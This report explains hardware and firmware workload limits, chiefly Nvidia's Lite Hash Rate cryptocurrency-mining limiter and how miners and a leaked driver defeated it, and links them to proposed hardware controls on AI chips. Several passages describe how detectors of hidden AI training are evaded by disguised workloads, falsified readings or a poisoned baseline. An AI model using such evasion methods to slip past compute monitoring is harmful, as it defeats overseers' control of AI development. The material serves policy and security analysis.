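# Commercial Precedents for Firmware Limits on Computing Workloads, and How They Were Bypassed

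## What a workload restriction is and where it can be enforced

A workload restriction limits what kind of work a device will do, or how much of it, when the hardware could do more. The best-known example is Lite Hash Rate, which Nvidia, the American designer of graphics chips, used in 2021 and 2022 to slow Ethereum mining on its GeForce RTX 30 cards while leaving games at full speed. Manufacturers sold deliberately limited hardware long before that, mostly to charge customers different prices for physically the same product. They have put the limit in the driver (the software on the host computer through which programs use a device), in firmware (software stored on the device that starts and controls it), in the circuits, and on their own servers. Hobbyists soon bypassed some of these limits, but others lasted as long as anyone cared about them.

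Several other arrangements can look like a workload restriction to a customer. A feature lock disables a whole function, regardless of the workload, until the owner pays or qualifies. McAfee's *Pricing Damaged Goods* (2007) describes two Sharp DVD players that could both play discs in the European PAL format, but the plastic cover of the cheaper player's remote control hid the button for doing so. A general performance cap slows all workloads equally. IBM's cheaper laser printer of 1990 was the more expensive model with a few added chips that halved its speed, according to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017).

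A contractual ban restricts what the buyer may do with a device without changing the device. In a licence for its GeForce software, Nvidia prohibited data-centre use except for blockchain processing, although the cards work the same way in a server rack as in a games PC. The founder of a cloud start-up who asked on Nvidia's developer forum about renting out such cards was told, in the thread *GeForce Software Licence*, that data-centre use violates the agreement. Nvidia (2025) repeats the ban, with no blockchain exception in that clause, and separately forbids users to circumvent technical limits in the software.

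A workload restriction is harder to build than any of these. A lock requires only a yes-or-no setting and a cap only a speed, but a workload restriction must distinguish forbidden work from permitted work while it runs, on a machine whose owner may be disguising the work.

### From the program down to the chip

Programs use a graphics chip through a driver, which passes commands to the device. Firmware on the device manages its resources, and the circuits do the arithmetic. Nvidia publishes few details of this process, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs much of it for the H100, a chip for AI data centres, by instrumenting the open-source parts of the driver and intercepting the traffic of the closed parts.

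The driver is the easiest place to put a check. It can identify the card model, the operating system and the program making the request, and return an error instead of passing the work on. But the driver runs on the customer's computer, so the customer can remove a check that exists only there by installing a different version, altering the driver or writing a new one. The driver is also not the only way to reach the chip. Gu and colleagues note that in the H100's ordinary mode, an administrator of the host computer can read and change the chip's control registers, the small memory cells that hold its settings. The H100's confidential-computing mode, which shields a customer's data from whoever runs the host, blocks most of this access. In their scan, the share of register fields that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% in ordinary mode to 0.02% in confidential-computing mode.

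A firmware check runs on the device and can go by what the chip is doing instead of what the program declares. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists clock cycles, energy and transfers to memory among the quantities a chip could meter, and notes that modern graphics chips already track many of them. The customer holds the device and may be able to overwrite the memory that stores the firmware, but the manufacturer can design the device to run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. On the H100, part of the firmware comes bundled with the driver. The customer's computer delivers it at start-up, and a security processor on the chip checks the signature before running it.

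A manufacturer can also enforce a restriction in the silicon, the layer below the firmware. At the factory, it can leave out a circuit, disconnect it or disable it with a permanent switch, and no software can then restore the function. After the sale, the owner would have to open the chip to change this, and the manufacturer cannot correct a mistake or sell the function later.

The check can also run outside the device, on a licence server operated by the manufacturer or a regulator. The customer cannot edit that server, but may be able to edit the component on the device that acts on its answer, so that the device runs the workload even when the server refuses permission. The check is stronger when the server supplies something the device lacks. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a document of the internet's main standards body, describes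 a manufacturer's service that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt one, only after the device has proved what state it is in. Deleting the check on the device would not help the owner, who would still lack the model or key.

### Signatures, fuses and attestation

Signed firmware is firmware that a device runs only if it carries the manufacturer's valid cryptographic signature. The manufacturer creates the signature with a secret private key, and the device checks it with the matching public key. Altering the firmware makes the signature invalid. The checking usually starts in a boot ROM, which is code built into the chip that nobody can rewrite. Nvidia's *Secure Boot*, which documents the company's Jetson boards, describes a boot ROM that authenticates the next piece of code to run, using keys stored in write-once fuses. That code can then check the code that runs after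 it, and so on.

A valid signature proves who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file contains the restriction or that the restriction works. If a manufacturer signs a version without the restriction and that version becomes public, every device will accept it.

The fuses are eFuses, bits on the chip that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. In Nvidia's example, a fuse value of 1 can become 3 or 5 but not 4, because 4 would need the lowest bit to return to 0. Manufacturers use eFuses to store keys, give each chip an identity, permanently disable functions and keep counts.

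Firmware signatures do not expire. Suppose version 1 of the firmware has a flaw that lets owners escape a limit, and version 2 fixes it. Version 1 still carries a genuine signature, so an owner could reinstall it. Nvidia's *Ratcheting* explains that the device therefore also needs a version check. This check, called rollback protection, refuses signed firmware older than a stored minimum version. In the scheme Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* describes for Jetson boards, the device compares the software's version number with a number held in fuses. If the two match, the software loads. If the software is newer, it loads and the device burns more fuses to raise the minimum. If the software is older, start-up stops.

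One Jetson component has 128 fuse bits for its counter, so Nvidia can raise its minimum version at most 128 times. Because fuses are scarce, later components have none of their own. Their minimum versions are stored in a configuration file, and the fuses protect the version of that file. The minimum rises only when newer firmware reaches the device, so a board that is never updated keeps accepting its old version, however many fuses it has.

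Remote attestation is a signed report by which a device proves to someone elsewhere what firmware it runs. Birkholz and colleagues name three roles. The attester is the device that produces the evidence, the verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict, for instance by admitting the device to a network. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found, it goes like this:

1. During manufacture Nvidia burns a unique identity key into the chip's fuses.
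2. At start-up the chip mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, and it signs its reports with that key.
3. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of some component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
4. The verifier checks that Nvidia has not revoked the chip's certificates, fetches the expected fingerprints from an Nvidia service and compares them with the report.

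Attestation on its own stops no work. It tells an outsider that something is wrong, and the outsider then needs something to withhold.

Engineers built many of these mechanisms to protect a device's user from third parties. With a workload restriction, the possible attacker is the person holding the device, a change that O'Gara and colleagues stress. The threat model for the H100's confidential-computing mode includes a hostile host but excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside.

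### Why firms disable hardware that works

Economists call a deliberately worsened product a damaged good. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996), the source of the term, argues that manufacturers damage part of their output to charge different buyers different prices, and that this can leave everyone better off.

Disabling part of a chip can raise the maker's profit. Suppose a chip costs $100 to make. An office buyer values it at $300, with or without its maths unit. An engineer values it at $600 with the unit and $300 without. If the maker sells only the full chip, its best price is $600, which only the engineer pays, for a profit of $500. If the maker also disables the maths unit in some chips and sells those for $300, the office buyer now buys one, the engineer still pays $600 for the full chip, and profit rises to $700.

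Whether a damaged version raises profit depends on how much the damage lowers the chip's value to each buyer. If disabling the unit took a fifth off the chip's value for both buyers, the maker could sell the damaged chip for only $240, and it would have to cut the full chip to $360 to stop the engineer from switching. The two versions would then earn $400, less than the single version did. Let *v* be what a buyer would pay for the full product, λ(*v*) what the same buyer would pay for the damaged one, and *c* the cost of making either. McAfee proved that selling both versions raises profit if (λ(*v*) − *c*)/(*v* − *c*) falls as *v* rises, around the price that a seller of one version would set. The ideal damage lowers the product's value to the high-value buyer as much as possible without lowering it for the low-value buyer. A workload restriction can come close to that because it can impair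 one valuable use without affecting the others.

Intel's 486SX is the standard example of a restricted processor. Intel had been shipping the 486DX, which had a built-in unit for floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractions and very large numbers), in volume since late 1989. In 1991 it added the 486SX, in which that unit did not work. An upgrade, the 487SX, restored the missing function. All three chips used essentially the same silicon. In a May trade newsletter, Tredennick (1991) listed the 486DX at $588, the 486SX at $258, and the 487SX at $799.

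The better evidence is against the rumour that Intel used the 486SX to sell chips with faulty floating-point units. In the comments under the OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia*, a reader who says he was Intel's product engineer for the first two versions of the 486SX writes that yields were excellent and that Intel never tested the unit in these chips. He says the motive was price segmentation, under pressure from cheaper processors made by Intel's rival AMD. This is one person's recollection, but the dates fit, because Intel sold no 486SX in the 486's first 18 months or so, when faulty chips should have been most plentiful. In the original 486SX, a bond wire, one of the fine wires that connect a chip to its package, disabled the unit. In later versions, Intel left the unit out of the silicon.

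The price gap between the 486SX and the full chip gave owners a reason to reconnect the disabled unit. An owner who managed it would have had a $588 chip for $258 and avoided a $799 upgrade. Damaged goods in general create the same incentive. In McAfee's model, suppose a buyer who is indifferent between the two versions values the full product at *x* and the damaged one at λ(*x*). The seller can then charge a premium of exactly *x* − λ(*x*) for the full version. Removing the damage is worth the same amount to that buyer, and at least as much to anyone who values the full product more. A bypass is therefore attractive to every customer the seller meant to charge the premium, provided the money, effort and risk it takes add up to less than the price gap. Bypassing the restriction on the Sharp DVD player took almost none of these, and enthusiasts soon had the hidden function working. The 486SX's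 bond wire, however, was inside the chip package, where software could not reach it.

### What it means for a restriction to last

Writers on AI policy study these products because some of them propose something similar for AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would need an on-chip licence, a signed message that lets one particular chip work or do a stated amount of work. The chips would slow down or stop once they had used up the licence. They name secure boot and Intel On Demand, under which Intel sells licences that unlock functions of its processors, as existing relatives. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models and suggested that such chips might be exempt from export controls, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington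 think tank. CNAS's earlier *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a security module that would block a chip without a current licence, but acknowledged that commercial versions of the technology are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

The durability of a restriction depends on both how long it holds and on what share of devices. A laboratory that spends a month removing the restriction from one chip has defeated it, but every other chip of that model remains limited. If someone instead publishes a file that unlocks any card of a given model in minutes, every owner who wants to remove the restriction can do so, though most cards may still run the limited firmware because their owners never cared. A high share of restricted devices can therefore indicate either strong protection or weak demand for the forbidden work.

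A restriction can also end without a bypass if the company that imposed it withdraws it, perhaps because the market has changed or the limit has become more trouble than it is worth. Statisticians would call such a case censored. If a manufacturer withdraws a limit after 15 months and nobody has broken it, we know that it held for at least 15 months against the people who were trying, but not how much longer it would have held.

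## Recognising forbidden work: Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Lite Hash Rate had to recognise mining for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that in 2021 paid people to guess answers to a mathematical puzzle. Graphics cards can make these guesses quickly, and a miner's income rose with the number of guesses a card made per second, called the hash rate.

Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, reported that professional miners were buying cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, while gamers found empty shelves. Cryptocurrency prices were at record highs, and as long as Ethereum traded above roughly $1,000, miners would value a card more than gamers did. Mining caused only part of the shortage. Broekhuijsen, in *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7*, noted that the RTX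 30 cards were already selling out before mining became so profitable.

On 18 February 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the card's drivers would "detect specific attributes of the Ethereum cryptocurrency mining algorithm" and cut the hash rate by around 50%. It also announced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a separate line of cards for miners. The RTX 3060 was a damaged good meant to deter miners. The CMP cards were also damaged, but in a way that made them useless to gamers, because they had no display outputs.

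Nvidia said its purpose was to get GeForce cards to gamers. Smith and Cutress saw a second motive, which was to protect Nvidia's own sales from used mining cards like those that had hurt them after the previous mining boom. CMP cards cannot drive a monitor, so miners could not resell them to gamers. That made them a worse purchase for miners, and their performance did not make up for it. By Nvidia's figures, the fastest CMP card made 86 million guesses a second (86 MH/s) on 320 watts. An ordinary RTX 3080 without a limiter made 98 MH/s on 224 watts.

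### What gives Ethereum mining away

Ethereum's puzzle used an algorithm called Ethash, which depends on memory far more than on arithmetic. The card holds a dataset of several gigabytes in its memory. For each guess, it reads 64 pieces of that dataset, 128 bytes apiece. The result of each read determines the location of the next, so the reads are scattered across the dataset in an unpredictable order. Each guess requires reading about 8 kilobytes, so an RTX 3080 making 98 million guesses a second reads roughly 800 gigabytes a second, about all its memory can deliver. Mining sustains this load for days with hardly any variation, while the load from a game changes from scene to scene.

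Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, thought Ethereum mining was easy to distinguish from games and even from other kinds of computing. The limiter very likely monitored memory traffic, but this is an outsider's inference because Nvidia shared few technical details.

Miners could not switch to a different calculation because the network accepted only answers produced by its own algorithm. Changing that algorithm would have split the currency in two, as one reader remarked under Smith and Cutress's article. Miners could change only the calculation's timing and what ran alongside it, whereas a virus writer can rewrite the whole program as long as it still does its damage.

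According to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the limiter slowed only Ethash and closely related algorithms, not the mining of other currencies. This narrow scope made it easier to avoid slowing legitimate programs, but it also left a gap that miners later exploited.

### Missed miners and slowed customers

A detector of this kind turns its measurements into a score, and its maker chooses the score at which the penalty starts. A high threshold lets some miners escape, while a low one slows legitimate programs that resemble mining. Better measurements can reduce these errors, but as long as some legitimate programs score higher than some miners, no threshold will separate the two groups completely.

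Before the RTX 3060 came out, some commenters expected Nvidia to have trouble recognising mining. Billy Tallis, commenting under Smith and Cutress's article, contrasted the task with Intel's ban on overclocking (running a processor faster than its rated speed), since hardware can easily measure speed but not a program's purpose. He thought Nvidia was in effect putting an antivirus engine into its drivers. A reader of Broekhuijsen's article worried that the limiter would slow 3D art programs such as Blender. Three months after the launch, however, Smith had not seen the limiter trigger on anything but Ethereum mining.

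Detectors with a wider target have done worse. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) describes a detector for hidden mining programs on graphics cards. It caught 80% of the mining samples and wrongly flagged 20% of the legitimate programs that used the card heavily. Suppose 1,000 people run demanding programs on their cards and 50 of them are mining. At those rates, a limit triggered by this detector would slow 40 miners and 190 legitimate users.

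Nvidia offers software that detects cryptocurrency mining in data centres. It reads logs of power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speeds, and estimates the probability of mining at each moment. Nvidia's *Anomalous Behavior Profiling with Forest Inference Library (FIL) Example* acknowledges that detection can be difficult because mining workloads "appear similar to other valid workloads". Ethereum mining on a GeForce card, by contrast, is easy to detect. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the data-centre tool looks for mining in general and that its coarse logs miss details that would be visible in memory traffic. An Nvidia patent application, published in May 2023 and listed in Justia's *Nvidia Patent Applications*, covers the broader task of using such measurements to distinguish between mining, neural networks and graphics.

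Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the forbidden work is rare. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that tells whether a chip is training an AI model or doing something else, such as inference (running a finished model). It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, sampled once a second, and the data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The classifier was 98.2% accurate, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else, based on a single half-minute of readings. At those rates, if 10 chips in 1,000 were training, it would flag nearly all 10 and about 30 others. Rahman and Tajdari note that users can adjust the threshold for flagging a chip. A regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms than a cloud company that has to keep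 its customers.

The harm done by false detections depends on the penalty as well as the error rate. Nvidia halved the speed of mining instead of stopping it, so a wrongly flagged customer's program would have run slowly but still worked. The drawback was that detected miners also kept half the card's output.

### The versions and the cards they covered

Nvidia extended the limiter in May 2021. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Nvidia's Wuebbling announced that newly manufactured RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would have a reduced Ethereum mining rate and an "LHR" label on the box. Cards that customers had already bought would keep their full speed. Nvidia had little choice, because owners of older cards could keep their older drivers, as Smith and Cutress had observed in February.

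Neither announcement numbers the versions of the limiter. The trade press and the makers of mining software did that, usually as follows.

| Usual name | Cards | First sold | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHRv1 | RTX 3060 | February 2021 | Detection of Ethereum mining and a rate cut of about half |
| LHRv2 | Revised RTX 3060; newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080; RTX 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti | May to June 2021 | Firmware that refuses drivers from before the limiter |
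| LHRv3 | RTX 3050; RTX 3080 with 12 GB of memory | January 2022 | A changed detection method, according to the trade press |

Several entries in the table are based on inference or testing by outsiders. Smith judged that the cards announced in May had the same limiter as the revised RTX 3060, but Nvidia did not say so. That spring TechPowerUp reported a leak that the revised chips would have new identification numbers, which the drivers would use to identify the cards to slow. The RTX 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti did not have the LHR label. Buyers learned of the limit from rumours before the release and tests after it, according to 2Miners, which runs a mining pool (a service that lets miners combine their work and share the reward).

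The top card, the RTX 3090, never got a limiter. Smith attributes this to weaker demand from miners, since the $1,500 card took longer to earn back its price than cheaper cards did. TechRadar's *Beware* mentions a limiter on Nvidia's RTX A-series workstation cards too, but both of Nvidia's announcements mention only GeForce.

### How mining software recovered the lost speed

The first report of a bypass was false. In March 2021, gaming and cryptocurrency sites repeated a claim from Twitter that Chinese miners had cracked the RTX 3060. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* reports that none of the Chinese miners and pool operators asked had seen a working method that took the card above 40 MH/s. The limiter first failed when Nvidia accidentally released a driver that partly disabled it.

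Mining software made its first lasting gain against Nvidia's limiter in August 2021. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported that a new version of the mining program NBMiner raised limited cards from 50% of their full Ethereum rate to between 68% and 70%. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner* relayed one owner's test, in which an RTX 3060 Ti went from 30 to 40.5 MH/s. Smith and Cutress had listed the same model without a limiter at 60 MH/s, so the program recovered about a third of the lost speed.

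In October 2021 a rival program, T-Rex, began using the part of the card that was still idle to mine a second currency, which the limiter did not restrict, while mining Ethereum at a rate low enough to avoid triggering the limiter. The split was about 30% Ethereum and 70% the other currency, and TechSpot's *New software circumvents Nvidia's LHR limiter by dual mining* noted that the reverse split did not work.

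2Miners tested T-Rex that month on two RTX 3080 Ti cards. According to 2Miners, each card could mine Ethereum at about 64 MH/s with the limiter in force and 116 MH/s without it. T-Rex reached about 85 MH/s when mining Ethereum alone. When it mined Ethereum and Ravencoin together, each card ran at 34 to 35 MH/s on Ethereum, or 30% of its full rate, and at about 65% of its full rate on Ravencoin. Together, these shares used about 95% of the card's capacity. Pairing Ethereum with Ergo raised the total to about 100%, though the card ran less steadily. The limiter still held Ethereum mining well below full speed, as designed, but it no longer left much of the card unused.

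Owners who wanted to mine Ethereum at their card's full speed were an easy target for fraud. In February 2022 someone advertised an "LHR v2 Unlocker" that would supposedly remove the limit with modified firmware and a special driver from a private server. TechSpot's *This GPU hash rate unlocker was just malware* shows a public warning against it dated 23 February. Shilov's *Nvidia RTX LHR Mining Unlocker Is Malware* reports that the file unlocked nothing and infected a Windows component. Shilov's outlet, Tom's Hardware, had linked to the download in its first story and had to remove the links.

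NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced the real full bypass on 7 May 2022, according to The Cryptonomist. Its QuickMiner program restored the full Ethereum mining rate on nearly every limited card. ForkLog's *Nvidia mining limiter bypassed on GPUs using a utility* reports an increase from 80 to nearly 117 MH/s on an RTX 3080 Ti. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked for the RTX 3080* cites a test by the Polish site Benchmark.pl that found 117 MH/s, up from 85 to 88. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports an increase from 77 to between 108 and 110 MH/s in the site's own test, in which the testers chose not to run the card's memory any hotter.

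The starting figures in these reports differ, probably because most were measured with the limiter already partly bypassed. The total gain was over 80% from the 64 MH/s that 2Miners gave for the limiter in full force, and miners had had part of that gain since the previous August. A few RTX 3060 owners told PC Gamer's sources that they saw no improvement.

NiceHash did not explain its method, presumably to make a fix harder, as Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* suggests. Outsiders could not tell whether the program hid its memory pattern from the detector or interfered with the limiter in some other way. Either way, it ran on Nvidia's official drivers and did not need altered firmware, so it defeated the system that recognised and slowed mining without breaking the firmware's signatures. The bypass was also reusable, since any owner of a covered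 card on Windows could download the same program.

The limit on the two LHRv3 cards lasted a little longer. Tom's Hardware found that its 12 GB RTX 3080 still mined at about 65 MH/s after the May announcement. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that NiceHash had raised the two cards from about 50% to 90% of full speed before the end of the month. Guru3D's *NVIDIA LHR version 3 anti-crypto algorithm for RTX 3050/3080 12GB* took how quickly this happened as a sign that the new version had not been hard to break. LHRv3 had lasted about four months from the cards' launch, while LHRv2 had lasted about three months before partial evasion and a year before the full bypass.

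### When the program changes its pattern

Nobody outside Nvidia knows the detector's exact threshold, but a simplified version shows why miners could get around it and what drawbacks a fix would have had. Suppose the detector fires when Ethereum-like reads take up more than 70% of the card's memory capacity, and the penalty cuts mining to 50% of full speed. A program that tries to mine at full speed gets 50%, while one that slows down until the detector stops firing gets just under 70%. In general, a miner can reach the penalised rate or the highest rate that escapes detection, whichever is higher.

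Nvidia could respond by lowering the threshold to 45%. Miners would then gain nothing by hiding, because they would keep 50% if caught. But the card would also slow any scientific or database program that makes scattered reads at more than 45% of capacity. A harsher penalty would not deter hidden miners, who never incur it, and would hurt wrongly flagged customers more. At the extreme, Nvidia could stop trying to recognise mining and cap all scattered memory reads at half speed. Miners could not evade this cap by disguising their work, since every guess needs its 8 kilobytes. But it would turn the workload restriction into a general performance cap that routinely slows honest customers' programs.

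None of these changes stops a miner who is held to 45% on Ethereum from using the other 55% of the card to mine a second currency. Nvidia could have added detectors for other currencies, but each would have needed its own threshold and might have wrongly flagged a different set of legitimate programs.

Miners also had an unusual advantage in finding the threshold, because the limiter slowed the card when it detected mining. A program could raise its rate until the card slowed, then back off. T-Rex did this automatically. In one of 2Miners' tests, it started mining Ethereum at about 35 MH/s and over two hours settled between 26 and 30 MH/s. Every customer had a working copy of the detector and could test ways to disguise mining on it indefinitely, at no risk.

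Rahman and Tajdari ran this contest for AI training over five rounds, inventing disguises and then retraining the classifier to catch them. Before any retraining, detection rates for the first disguises ranged from 6% to 96%. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had seen. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and its disguises escaped detection up to 94% of the time. Retraining again enabled the classifier to catch the disguises it had seen, but when Rahman and Tajdari left one of these out of the training data, the classifier caught it only 43% to 87% of the time. The defender could therefore always catch up, but only after seeing the disguise. The results also assume that the evader cannot falsify the readings, which an owner who controls the driver might well do.

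Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took readings that did not depend on the chip's owner by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, an AI data-centre chip. They tested four ways of disguising training, each time fitting a classifier to three and testing it on the fourth. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the hardest one between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the AI model, until they added a rule for a brief dip in power that training leaves behind. They wrote that rule after seeing the disguise, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the method would detect a new one. The classifier handled unfamiliar AI models better than unfamiliar disguises.

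In those tests, the disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, because the program had to pause or do decoy work. A miner using T-Rex lost almost nothing, because the filler work was mining a second currency, which also earned money. How well a detector deters evasion therefore depends partly on whether the disguise is useful to the evader.

A maker can also train the detector on permitted work alone. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector on the current a chip draws when idle or doing inference, and had it flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of time segments that contained forbidden training, including training under five disguises, though it had been trained on no examples of either. The weakness is that an operator could secretly train a model while the permitted work is being recorded, and the detector would then learn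 to accept training and not flag it later.

That approach suits an operator who declares in advance what a chip will do. Nvidia could hardly have used it on GeForce cards, which are sold to run games and programs that haven't been written yet. Each new release would have looked suspicious until Nvidia added it to the list.

Nvidia could build an improved detector into new models, as it did with LHRv3, but cards already sold would get it only if their owners installed a new driver. Tom's Hardware remarked in May 2022 that owners of the older limited cards could keep the drivers they had.

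## Keeping unrestricted software off the card: Nvidia's accidental driver release and its repair

A detector limits mining only if the card runs software that contains it. Nvidia had put the detection in the RTX 3060's drivers, which run on the owner's computer, so miners could try to find or make a driver without it. On 19 February 2021, Nvidia's communications head, Bryan Del Rizzo, wrote on Twitter that this would not work because the limiter was "not just a driver thing". He said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing it.

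According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, Nvidia first said that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter", then changed this to "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver". The second claim is narrower and easier to defend because it does not cover a mining program that fools the detector or a driver that never had the limiter.

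### What the handshake could guarantee

Nvidia did not publish the details of the handshake. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) describes it as a set of signature checks on the firmware and the driver. The card would therefore reject edited firmware or a driver with the detector removed. Nvidia had also encrypted its cards' firmware since the Turing generation, which came before the RTX 30 cards, so owners could not read it out, change it and load it back.

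That left genuine software as the weak point. Before the card went on sale, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021) argued that writing new firmware from scratch would be very hard, and that a card maker or someone else in the supply chain was more likely to leak a firmware version that allowed mining. Even then, the article argued, someone would have to rewrite the driver to match. Genuine software that allowed mining did get out, but it was a driver rather than firmware, and Nvidia itself released it by accident.

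A signature proves only where a file came from, so the limit was safe as long as every driver Nvidia signed for the RTX 3060 contained the limiter. All of them did when the card went on sale. When a reader asked Smith why miners would not keep using an old driver, he replied that no RTX 3060 driver without the limiter had existed until then. Nvidia therefore had to keep the limiter in every driver it released for the card, including test versions, for as long as Ethereum mining was profitable.

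### Driver 470.05

Nvidia kept unrestricted software off the RTX 3060 for less than three weeks. In the second week of March 2021, it released a beta driver, version 470.05, to developers and to members of the Windows Insider Program, through which Microsoft lets volunteers test unfinished versions of Windows. The driver was meant to let programs in Windows' built-in Linux environment use Nvidia chips for computing, but it lacked part of the code that slowed Ethereum mining. On about 15 March, 18 days after the card went on sale, the Japanese site PC Watch reported that owners could get past the limit.

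Early accounts disagreed about whether bypassing the limit required tampering. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) understood PC Watch to mean that owners needed a modified driver and modified firmware. XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked* translated the same report as meaning that they needed neither. The German site HardwareLuxx then tried several combinations on an RTX 3060 that had previously reached at most 21.7 MH/s. A modified driver and firmware together gave 35 MH/s, according to bit-tech, but simply installing driver 470.05 and leaving the firmware alone gave over 41 MH/s, so owners did not have to defeat a signature check.

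Nvidia withdrew the driver about a day after the news broke, according to Thubron's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter* (2021). In a press statement, the company admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter "in some configurations". Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted* reported that by 17 March other people had already uploaded copies elsewhere.

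Smith explains that the secure handshake worked as designed, which is a better account than Notebookcheck's claim that the driver somehow broke it. The card checked 470.05, found a genuine Nvidia signature and ran the driver. Nvidia's control over its releases failed, because somebody published a signed driver containing code meant for internal use. Manufacturers can guard against this by signing internal versions with a separate key that only their own test cards accept. Since ordinary RTX 3060 cards accepted 470.05, Nvidia either had no such separation or did not apply it to this driver.

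bit-tech wondered whether Nvidia might have freed single cards on purpose while keeping the limit on serious mining rigs. An accident is more likely, given that Nvidia withdrew the driver at once and changed later cards so that they would refuse it.

### The checks that still held

The "some configurations" in Nvidia's statement excluded most large mining operations. According to Notebookcheck, Andreas Schilling of HardwareLuxx found that 470.05 lifted the limit only on a computer's primary card, and only with a display connected. A secondary card, or one with no display, slowed down again after a few minutes. Smith reported that the driver still checked the width of the card's PCIe link, which connects it to the rest of the computer.

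Mining needs little traffic over that link, so miners often attach many cards to one computer through narrow connections. Thubron noted that the riser cables found in big mining rigs would not work with the leaked driver. Anyone who wanted to run several RTX 3060 cards at full speed needed a motherboard with enough proper slots.

These checks depend on how the computer is put together, regardless of what program is running. They rarely inconvenience gamers, who normally have one card in a full-width slot with a monitor plugged into it, but a hobbyist mining on a desktop PC has the same setup. According to Thubron, miners could also pass the display check without a real monitor for each card.

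Small miners therefore gained the most. The driver ran only on Windows, and industrial miners preferred Linux. Smith estimated the profit from an unlimited RTX 3060 at around $5 a day, so a card bought at its official price of $329 would have paid for itself in about 66 days, or at least twice as long with the hash rate halved. In March Smith thought the driver had badly weakened the limiter, but by the end of April he judged that it still largely worked because of these additional checks.

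### The repair

Nvidia released the fix in driver 466.27 on 29 April 2021. *Metro Exodus PC Enhanced Edition Game Ready Driver* (Burnes, 2021), Nvidia's announcement, is mostly about new games, but near the end it says that the driver updates the RTX 3060's hash limiter and "is required for products shipped starting mid-May 2021". In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith (2021) took this to mean that new cards would not work with any older driver, including 470.05.

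Nvidia develops several series of drivers side by side, and 466.27 was newer than the leaked driver, 470.05, despite its lower number. If the new cards had only compared public version numbers, they would have accepted the leaked driver, so they must have had another way to tell old drivers from new ones.

Nvidia did not explain how the cards enforced the new minimum. Smith's educated guess was a chain of three requirements:

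1. Nvidia burns one or more eFuses in each new chip, so that the chip rejects older firmware.
2. The newer firmware rejects older drivers.
3. The newer drivers contain the limiter, and enforce it or help to.

This is rollback protection with an extra step, since the firmware extends the version requirement to software running on the host computer. Without the fuses, an owner could have installed the old firmware on a new card, which would then have accepted driver 470.05. Smith compared the arrangement to game console security, which Nvidia had experience with from making the Nintendo Switch's main chip.

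New chip IDs may also have played a part. *GeForce 466.27 WHQL* (Bauduin, 2021) relayed a VideoCardz report that the GA106-302 chip would replace the RTX 3060's original GA106-300, whereas Smith had presumed that the chip was unchanged. If the new chip reported a different ID to the computer, driver 470.05 might not have recognised it, and Nvidia would have relied less on fuses. Nvidia could also have used both mechanisms together.

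The repair seems to have lasted, since the mining programs that later bypassed the limiter did not need a revised card to accept driver 470.05.

### Why cards already sold stayed unlocked

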